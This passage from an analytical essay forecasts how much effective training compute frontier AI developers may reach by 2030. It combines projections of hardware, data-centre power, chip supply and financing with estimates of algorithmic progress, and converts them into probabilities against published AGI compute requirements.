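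Better data gave a 12× gain and better model designs gave 3.7×. As in the LSTM study, the gains didn't fully multiply. The newest design with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, which is less than the 44× from multiplying the two gains. The 3.7× is lower than the further 10× or so that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to changes in the core learning algorithm since 2018, perhaps because the runs were too small to show the full gains.

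If most progress comes from data, it might not need ever larger training runs, and it might even help large runs less than small ones. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can tolerate poor text and does worse if heavy filtering means training on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study that found the benefit of filtering shrinks with compute until the best policy is not to filter at all. On this account, gains from data shrink with scale while gains from model design grow, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would overstate how much of the progress at the frontier comes from data.

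Neither study settles what happens at the frontier. Patel and Han mostly compared different selections from the same web crawl, and didn't test text written by models or paid experts. Better data can also make the scaling curve steeper, and its gains would then grow with scale after all.

### Progress without much more compute

Ho also notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 with little growth in training compute. A fixed set of scale-dependent methods can't explain this, because their gains only increase when runs get larger. Ho thinks better data is a more plausible explanation. New methods could also explain it, whether or not their gains depend on scale.

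Mertens and colleagues find that advances at the frontier come mainly from more compute, while technical progress has its largest effects on smaller models. This seems to conflict with the LSTM experiments, because if gains grow with scale, the smallest models should benefit least. But the two studies measure different things. Mertens and colleagues use benchmark scores, and distillation and training text aimed at particular skills both raise small models' scores a great deal. The LSTM experiments train a Transformer and an LSTM on the same web pages, so neither technique plays a part.

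Developers' choices may also explain why so many past gains depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If they expected compute to stay fixed, they might look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record would then understate how much progress is possible without more compute. This argument is plausible but has little evidence so far. Academics have worked under tight compute limits for years, yet Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains at small scale.

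### What to expect at fixed compute

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress may be slow after training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available compute, and then capabilities stagnate. Forethought agrees that past algorithmic progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, and that forecasters should lower their estimates if the future resembles the past.

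But Forethought argues that scale dependence is also a reason to raise them, because it makes the past a worse guide. If each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements worthwhile, the set available at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP may be much richer than the one at 10¹⁸. Researchers who stopped scaling at 10³² FLOP could then have years of productive work left on methods that were unusable before.

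Larger experiments also make such methods easier to recognise. A new idea usually competes with an older one whose settings researchers have spent years tuning, so an advantage of a few percent is easy to miss. If the advantage grows to 100×, even a clumsy implementation will reveal it. In Forethought's example, researchers who had never heard of the Transformer would find it hard to overlook in 2026, because a badly built one would still far outperform an LSTM. By the same reasoning, a limit on compute would hold back the discovery of these methods as well as their use. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small experiments and overtake them only in large ones.

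Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Developers therefore need large experiments partly to find out which improvements to discard.

The case for lowering the estimate has more evidence behind it because it rests on measured slopes, though the experiments were small. The case for raising it depends mostly on our not knowing what larger runs will make possible. Forethought supports it with an analogy to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that no other primate's can. The analogy makes it conceivable that larger runs offer more improvements to find, but it doesn't show that AI researchers will find them. For 2030, it matters more immediately that A, the algorithmic gain in the forecasting formula, partly depends on C. If training runs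 turn out smaller than expected, algorithmic gains will probably be smaller too.

### Reinforcement learning

All the measurements above concern pre-training. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with the compute used, like the one Gundlach and colleagues published for the Transformer.

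There are good reasons to expect algorithmic gains to depend on scale. Reinforcement learning does little for a model that always fails at a problem, because there are no successes to reinforce. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones. Ho points out that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, but it became important at around the scale of GPT-4. Ho also cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves instead of just shifting them.

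Reinforcement learning would be difficult to test as cleanly as in the LSTM comparison, because it comes after several other stages of training that each affect the result. Its main value is probably in teaching skills that carry over to unfamiliar problems, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. Forethought still thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend strongly on scale. If so, the tenfold gain attributed to early reasoning models was available only because developers had already trained large models to apply the technique to.

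## How large a training run could be by 2030

The size of the largest training run, C in the forecasting formula, is easier to project than the requirement or the algorithmic gain because it depends on chips, data centers and power stations, which take years to build. But developers choose how much of that hardware to use for a single run, and they rarely disclose the amount.

### The largest runs of 2026

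Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Other developers have probably passed that since, but they often keep their training compute secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027.

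The best public clue is OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The GPUs were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, and figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* imply a peak of about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each. If OpenAI used 30% of that peak for 100 days, the run took about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

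The length of the run and the utilisation are assumptions. Higher-precision arithmetic would halve the figure, while a longer and more efficient run could double it, so anything from 7 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is plausible. A base of 10²⁷ FLOP for late 2026 is reasonable but could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

That base is only twice Grok 4's compute after more than a year, well short of the trend of fivefold growth per year. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the trend mostly describes earlier runs. Growth in the largest runs can also stall while spending rises. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training in 2025 and trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Its research compute budget still rose that year, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

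### What Epoch AI projected

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The study considered four limits. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

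| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run it would allow, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

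Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts of capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and training for three times as long by a factor of three. Together these would cut it by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. If training still took 72 days, as Llama's did, the run would need about 17 gigawatts.

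Latency is the time data takes to pass through a model and between chips. Training steps have to run one after another, and processing more examples in each step helps only up to a point, so adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. This limits how large a run can be if it has to finish in a given time, but the limit is well above the projection.

The data limit is less of a physical barrier, because a developer can train on the same text again. A shortage of data might start to make extra compute less useful at 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the low end of the limit's range. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggested that images, video, text written by models and reasoning training could make up for the shortage.

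The same report projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models at the time. If Grok 4 is the baseline, that is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2.5 times the 2024 projection. But the 2024 study estimated what supply would allow, while the 2025 report mostly extended existing trends and argued that nothing would clearly stop them.

### Chips, sites and developers in 2026

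The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training runs are projected to grow. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock has grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

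A single training run's compute can grow faster than the total supply for years because the run uses only a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while under way. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 270,000 H100s, under 2% of the 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

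The largest data centres have grown faster than the chip supply. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI gives an illustrative range of 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year to allow for errors in the estimates. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), holds the current record with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expects the record to return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

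These sites could already support much larger runs. At 30% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, eight times the assumed base, and Hyperion could perform 2 × 10²⁸. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by late 2027, equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. A fivefold annual increase from 10²⁷ would reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ in late 2028, so sites already planned are nearly large enough to sustain that pace for two years. A site isn't always a single training cluster, though, and its owner may need it to serve customers.

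The leading developers' computing capacity has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, ending 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Since chips also get cheaper, these budgets buy at least three to four times as much computing power each year.

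Power now looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. That year, Epoch AI expected all AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 GW by 2030, of which the developer with the most power might use 8 GW for one run. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts by 2027. If it comes close to that forecast, a 6 GW run in 2030 would take about half of its 2027 capacity.

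### How much of its compute a developer puts into one run

Most of a developer's compute goes to work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI put about 10% of its 2024 research compute budget into the final training runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. OpenAI also used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers.

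A developer could therefore triple the compute used in its final training run without buying more chips, by raising the run's share of research compute from 10% to 30%. But that would leave less compute for experiments, so the company might end up with a worse model. The estimates are shares of spending, and final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

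### What could slow growth, and when

Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that they will reach their economic limit in 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit exists because a developer who starts a run earlier has to commit to older chips and algorithms.

Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and that progress in chips and algorithms multiplies what each day of training is worth by e^(gL) over L years. A run of length L then achieves an amount proportional to

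L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. This makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. At the tenfold rate that Ho prefers for algorithms, the same formula gives only 4.6 months. Developers can add chips or change some methods during a run, so this isn't a strict limit. But if algorithms really are improving that fast, runs of three or four months have little left to gain from getting longer. Taking the 1.4-fold contribution out of fivefold annual growth leaves about 3.6-fold.

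The leading developers also can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, so they reach about 80% within five years. The stock has since grown only 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate they would reach 80% in early 2029, or sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI expanded as quickly. Even then, a developer could enlarge a training run by devoting more of its own compute to it.

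Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about six months, while building a very large power plant takes two to three years and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. A factory begun in late 2026 would start production in late 2030 at the earliest, so nearly all the chips for a 2030 run have to come from factories that already exist, are under construction or can expand within about two years.

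On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from 2030 to about 2035. That forecast started from a 2.2-fold annual increase in OpenAI's compute, but the company's spending has since tripled in a year, so longer lead times haven't yet slowed its growth. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two despite the longer lead times, because developers would shift compute to them from other uses.

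Money is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so increasing the total computing power of chips sold 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow about 1.7-fold a year. After four years, this would raise the world's AI investment from about $1 trillion a year to about $8 trillion, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Even the current growth in chip supply probably can't last until 2030 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

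Spending could level off well before then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend increasingly on lenders and investors.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged when the company's annualised revenue was around $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, guaranteed all but $4.5 billion of it. The unguaranteed part pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is convincing for the next year or two, but these deals are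 little evidence of whether investors would finance spending of several trillion dollars a year, and most of the chip loans depended on Broadcom agreeing to absorb losses.

### Three cases for 2030

All three cases start from 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 and run for four years. In the low case, the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the chip supply is growing now. The middle case reaches Epoch AI's 2024 projection, which now requires growth of about 3.8-fold a year. The high case continues the trend of fivefold growth a year.

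The table shows the hardware each run would need if it lasted 100 days at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. If performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the cost per H100-equivalent would fall to roughly $10,000 by 2030. The last two columns compare the hardware each run needs with the world's stock at the end of 2029. The first of these assumes the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the second assumes spending on chips stays flat after 2026.

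| Case | Largest run by late 2030, in FLOP | H100-equivalents | Hardware cost | Share of stock, 2.5-fold growth | Share of stock, flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 × 10²⁸ | 8 million | $80 billion | 1% | 3% |
| Middle | 2 × 10²⁹ | 39 million | $400 billion | 5% | 14% |
| High | 6 × 10²⁹ | 117 million | $1.2 trillion | 14% | 42% |

Doubling the length of the run would halve the figures in the last four columns. A middle-case run of 200 days would therefore need about $200 billion of hardware, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training cluster of 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also estimates $200 billion for the leading machine of 2030, with 2 million chips and a power demand of 9 GW.

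The middle case fits the 2026 data best. If the largest run grew 3.3-fold a year, as the record for a single site has, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It would reach 2.6 × 10²⁹ if it grew fourfold a year, the recent rate for OpenAI's computing power. The middle case could still hold if growth slowed in 2029, since two years of fivefold growth followed by two of 2.5-fold growth would give 1.6 × 10²⁹.

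The high case looks hard to reach because it requires a pace of growth that the largest runs don't seem to have kept up since Grok 4. If spending on chips levelled off, a 100-day run would also occupy over two-fifths of the world's stock of AI chips. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed that one developer could use at most about a quarter of AI capacity for a single run. A run of six months or more would fit within that limit, but faster algorithms make such long runs less attractive.

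The largest run could fall below the low case, reaching only about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2030, if spending stayed flat after 2026 and the run kept its present share of the world's chips. That would require developers to stop concentrating compute in their largest runs at the same time as investors stopped increasing their spending. An error in the 2026 base would also shift all three cases by the same factor, up to about half an OOM in either direction. For comparison, the low and high cases are 1.2 OOMs apart.

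## Converting 2030 hardware into effective compute

The largest training run of late 2030 may use between 4 × 10²⁸ and 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a middle case of 2 × 10²⁹. To compare these figures with a requirement, a forecaster multiplies them by A, the gain from better algorithms and data since the requirement's reference year. The conversions below use 2022 as the reference year, as does the interactive version of Davidson's model.

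### Eight years of progress

From the end of 2022 to the end of 2030 is eight years, so A is the yearly rate raised to the eighth power. At 2× a year, the bottom of the 80% interval in Epoch AI's newsletter, A is 256. At 3×, the best-known estimate for pre-training, it is about 6,600. At 10×, the newsletter's best guess for all training, it is 100 million. The middle hardware case at 3× a year then gives

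2 × 10²⁹ × 6,600 ≈ 1.3 × 10³³ effective FLOP

The table gives every combination, in effective FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

| Largest run by late 2030 | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³² | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| Middle: 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³³ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| High: 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10³² | 4 × 10³³ | 6 × 10³⁷ |

The lowest and highest entries are 6.8 OOMs apart. Moving from the low hardware case to the high one multiplies effective compute by 16, or 1.2 OOMs. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 2× to 10× a year multiplies it by about 390,000, or 5.6 OOMs. Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the spread, and a forecaster who knew the exact size of the largest run would still face most of the uncertainty. A rate of 50× a year, the top of the newsletter's interval, would add another 5.6 OOMs, but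 eight years at that pace is hard to believe.

Hardware may contribute more of the growth than algorithmic progress, but it adds less to the spread because forecasters know it better. The largest runs of early 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the middle case requires 4.3 OOMs of hardware growth, compared with 3.8 from eight years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Compute has also advanced the frontier more than efficiency has so far. Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute of the top-scoring models in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the efficiency gains they estimated.

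The 10³³ entry is in the middle of the table, but it uses one of the lower published rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated 6× a year for the most capable models, which would put the middle hardware case at 3 × 10³⁵. They also tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time, whatever their size, and found 9× a year. The 6× rate better fits the largest run of 2030, because the developer with the most compute won't necessarily have the best algorithms. Using 9× instead would raise the estimate by 1.4 OOMs over eight years.

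Half of the uncertainty about algorithmic progress from 2022 to 2030 is about the four years that have already passed, because nobody knows whether efficiency rose 16-fold or 10,000-fold between 2022 and 2026. If effective compute is measured relative to 2026 algorithms, the lowest entry becomes 6 × 10²⁹ and the highest 6 × 10³³, only 4 OOMs apart. But this narrower range is useful only if the requirement can be stated in terms of 2026 algorithms without first guessing how much algorithms have improved since 2022.

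In Tadepalli's model, effective compute instead means the amount of research work a stock of chips can do by running trained models, so values from that model don't belong in the table.

### Changing the reference year

Later algorithms need less compute for the same ability, so a requirement falls when the reference year moves forward and rises when it moves back. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then

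R in year 2 = (R in year 1) / g^(year 2 − year 1)

On a logarithmic scale, each year subtracts log g, which is about 0.3 OOM at 2×, 0.5 at 3× and 1 at 10×. The next table restates four central estimates in terms of 2022 algorithms. The first three are for transformative AI or AGI, and the fourth is a better guide to automating AI research.

| Requirement as published, in FLOP | Reference year | At 2× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
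|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's medium horizon: 3 × 10³⁴ | 2020 | 8 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³² |
| Davidson's median: 10³⁶ | 2020 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁴ |
| Direct Approach, rescaled: 10³² | 2023 | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³² | 10³³ |
| Based on late-2024 models: 2 × 10³² | 2022 | 7 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² | 4 × 10³³ |

Cotra's and Davidson's figures fall as the assumed rate of progress rises, because they are converted forward two years, from 2020 to 2022, but the Direct Approach figure rises because it is converted back a year.

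The last row changes even though its reference year is already 2022, because that estimate starts from the effective compute of models released in late 2024 and adds the OOMs they still seemed to lack. The original calculation assumed about two and a half years of progress at 3× a year. If progress was really 10× a year, those models had about 20 times more effective compute than assumed, and the requirement rises by the same factor.

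Skipping the conversion can make a requirement look too high or too low. Cotra's 3 × 10³⁴ is 1.4 OOMs above the 1.3 × 10³³ in the first table, but converting it to 2022 algorithms, at the same 3× a year of algorithmic progress, reduces the gap to 0.4 OOM. Leaving the Direct Approach figure in 2023 algorithms understates the requirement by a factor of 3 at 3× a year and by a factor of 10 at 10×.

Using two different rates in one forecast causes a similar error, which is harder to notice because the reference years match. Suppose that models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 are 3.3 OOMs short of automating research, as Davidson's curve implies if they already do 26% of it. At 3× a year since 2022, these models have 8 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP and the requirement is 2 × 10³². If the forecaster then compares that requirement with the table's 2 × 10³⁷, which uses 10× a year, the largest run of 2030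 seems to exceed it by 5 OOMs.

If algorithms improve 10× a year, though, the models of 2026 already have 10³¹ effective FLOP, so the requirement is 2 × 10³⁴ and the excess is 3 OOMs. The other two OOMs came from using a slow rate of algorithmic progress for the past and a fast one for the whole period. Counting forward from 2026 avoids this inconsistency. Hardware adds 2.3 OOMs and algorithms add 4, for a total of 6.3. The requirement is 3.3 OOMs above the 2026 models, which leaves an excess of 3.

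The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if the current trend continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. Compute would have to grow fivefold each year for about five years to reach that multiple, so the starting point must be the models of 2025. Multiplying the 10²⁷ FLOP assumed for late 2026 by 3,000 would count a year of growth twice and give 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about five times the high case.

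### Counting compute growth twice

The first table uses the same three algorithmic rates in every row, whether the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year or fivefold. But researchers measured those rates while training runs were growing quickly, and some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Part of the measured algorithmic progress therefore came from compute growth. A forecaster who lowers C but keeps the old rate for A counts gains that would have required the larger runs.

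Forethought's figures indicate the rough size of this error. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, while Forethought calculates a doubling time of about 13 months for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over four years, the faster rate gives six doublings, or a 64-fold gain, and the slower rate gives 3.7 doublings, or about a 13-fold gain. These gains differ by a factor of five, or 0.7 OOM.

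If Forethought's gains are counted from 2012 instead of 2017, they imply doubling times of about 11 and 21 months. The gains over four years are then about 21-fold and 5-fold, a loss of 0.6 OOM, so the longer period barely changes the adjustment.

How much of the 0.7 OOM to subtract depends on how far hardware growth slows. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, or 2.5 OOMs in four years. If the scale-dependent part of the gain rises in proportion to compute, each OOM of hardware growth brings about 0.28 OOM of algorithmic gain. The 64-fold gain then becomes:

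- 78-fold in the high hardware case
- 57-fold in the middle case
- 36-fold in the low case
- 23-fold if the largest run reaches only 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- 13-fold if it doesn't grow at all

In the middle case hardware grows about 3.8-fold a year, close to the pace at which the old rates were measured, so the correction is only 0.05 OOM. Even in the low case it is about a quarter of an OOM, which is small next to the 5.6 OOMs of uncertainty about the rate. The correction becomes important when growth nearly stops, and it accumulates, so another four years without growth would subtract a further 0.7 OOM. It would also be larger if the true rate is higher. If the measured rate is 10× a year and fixed-compute progress is slower by the same proportion, four years without growth would subtract 1.5 OOMs.

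With hardware growing at a steady pace, the correction stays small only if researchers keep finding methods whose gains grow with scale. A 2022 baseline already includes the Transformer, so these gains would have to come from newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models with many small experts.

Forethought notes that the 13-month figure applies only to the compute level used to calculate it, so forecasters also shouldn't treat it as the general rate of progress at fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues' revised results imply that between 2012 and 2023, efficiency doubled about every 31 months for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but about every nine months for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

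None of these doubling times measures how quickly algorithms would improve for runs held at 10²⁹ FLOP. Without the Transformer, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave less than a threefold gain over thirteen years at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Four years at that pace would give about a 1.4-fold gain, which is 1.7 OOMs less than the 64-fold gain. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because the count leaves out better data and post-training, but it shows how much the gain depends on whether researchers find another method as good as the Transformer.

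### Whether A and C can simply be multiplied

The effective compute of a single training run is defined as its physical compute times the gain at that amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues distinguish the compute-equivalent gain function, which gives the gain at every amount of compute, from a multiplier, which is the function's value for one particular model. Others often merge the two. Multiplying physical compute C by a multiplier A is exact if A is the function's value at the size of the 2030 run. In practice, forecasters take A from smaller or older runs and assume it still applies.

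The resulting error can be in either direction. Mixture-of-experts models have a sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP. If that advantage kept growing by about a quarter with each OOM of compute, it would be about 33-fold at 10²⁹ FLOP, and a forecaster who still used seven would underestimate effective compute by 0.7 OOM. Data filtering could lead to an overestimate if its benefit shrinks in larger runs.

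There is still a reasonable case for multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats capability as depending on the product of the two. Its main support is that capability scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many OOMs, so an extra OOM seems to raise scores by about the same amount anywhere in that range. If an OOM of efficiency has the same effect as an OOM of compute, a forecaster can add the OOMs together. The paper warns that this equivalence would fail if algorithmic progress depended on scale.

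*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also uses a single rate for progress in algorithms and data, and argues that methods which steepen the scaling curve would not change its results. But it examines whether developers with small budgets eventually catch up with the frontier, and its framework still applies in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. A 2030 forecast depends on how much progress happens by a particular date, so it is more sensitive to the error from using a single rate.

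The best practical argument for multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency is that nobody has the measurements needed for a better formula. That formula would require efficiency estimates at several scales, including the largest, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists these estimates among the data needed from AI companies. Until they are available, the product is good enough if hardware and algorithms both keep improving roughly as before, because using it then amounts to extending the trend in their combined effect.

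A projection of effective compute is less reliable when growth in either physical compute or algorithmic efficiency slows, because it is uncertain how much each contributed to past progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the Transformer may have made it easier to use extra compute effectively. If so, some of the progress they attribute to compute is due to the Transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a formula for its extreme case, in which algorithms outgrow the available compute. With A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, it sets

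capability = min(A, T) × T

When A is smaller than T, capability is the usual product, A × T. Once A is larger, capability is T², so better algorithms add nothing and each OOM of compute adds two OOMs of capability. The paper presents this as a limiting case, not an estimate, but it shows why a product fitted to data from years when compute was growing could badly overstate how much better algorithms can add without more compute.

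A developer in 2022 could not have carried out the largest training runs in the first table, even with unlimited chips, because there was too little data. According to the Chinchilla law, a 2022-style model trained with 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens, 20 times the top of Epoch AI's range for the data available by 2030. At 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP it would need over 10²⁰ tokens. Gundlach and colleagues add that if an older method stops improving, no amount of compute lets it match a newer one, so the newer method's gain has no defined value. If 2022 methods could never produce an automated researcher, the compute requirement can't be expressed in terms of 2022 algorithms, and only a later reference year makes sense.

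The hardware cases cover the entire training run, but the 3× rate covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's newsletter lists an informal estimate from Anthropic, given without reasoning, that post-training improves efficiency by another 3× a year. Multiplying the two gives 9× a year, which would raise effective compute in 2030 by 3.8 OOMs.

That is probably too generous, because gains measured separately often overlap, as they did in the Transformer experiments. The newsletter also cites estimates of 5× to 30× for typical post-training techniques. These are one-time gains, so treating them as a yearly rate assumes that new techniques of similar value will keep arriving.

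Multiplying physical compute by measured efficiency gains fails most clearly for distilled models because, as Epoch AI's newsletter explains, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without extending them. Suppose the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer distils it into a small model that performs almost as well with a thirtieth of the training compute. Multiplying 10²⁵ by the measured gain of 30 gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but distillation doesn't enable the developer to train a model equivalent to that without more hardware.

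Training on text written by a larger model causes the same problem when nobody counts the compute used to train and run that larger model. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, so the problem may affect frontier models too.

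## How the width and shape of the range decide the probability

The middle hardware case comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. If the largest training run reaches it and algorithms improve threefold a year, developers will have 1.3 × 10³³ effective FLOP by late 2030, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. Two forecasters who accept these figures and share a best guess for the compute required can still give very different probabilities, because one may be much surer of the guess than the other.

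### From spread to probability

Forecasters often give R, the requirement, a lognormal distribution, meaning that its exponent follows a bell curve. The median m is the exponent that R is equally likely to fall above or below. The standard deviation σ, in OOMs, gives the width, with about two-thirds of the probability lying within one σ of the median. For effective compute E,

reachable probability = Φ((log E − m)/σ)

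where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP. Effective compute of 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP, or about 10³³·¹, is 2.9 OOMs below that. If the estimate's standard deviation is 2 OOMs, the gap is 1.45 standard deviations, and the probability that this much compute is enough is 7%. The probability rises to 23% if the standard deviation is 4 OOMs and to 31% if it is 6.

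Crox's figure of 2 × 10³², based on models from late 2024, is 0.8 OOM below the effective compute of 2030. With this figure, a σ of 2 gives a probability of 66%, and a σ of 4 lowers it to 58%.

A wider range moves the probability toward 50% but never past it. It raises the probability when the median is out of reach and lowers it when the median is within reach. A forecaster with a median of 10³⁶ therefore can't get above 50% for 2030 just by being more uncertain.

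The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest effective compute from the earlier projections. The medians are published figures, but the standard deviations are round numbers chosen to show the effect of width, so all the percentages are illustrative.

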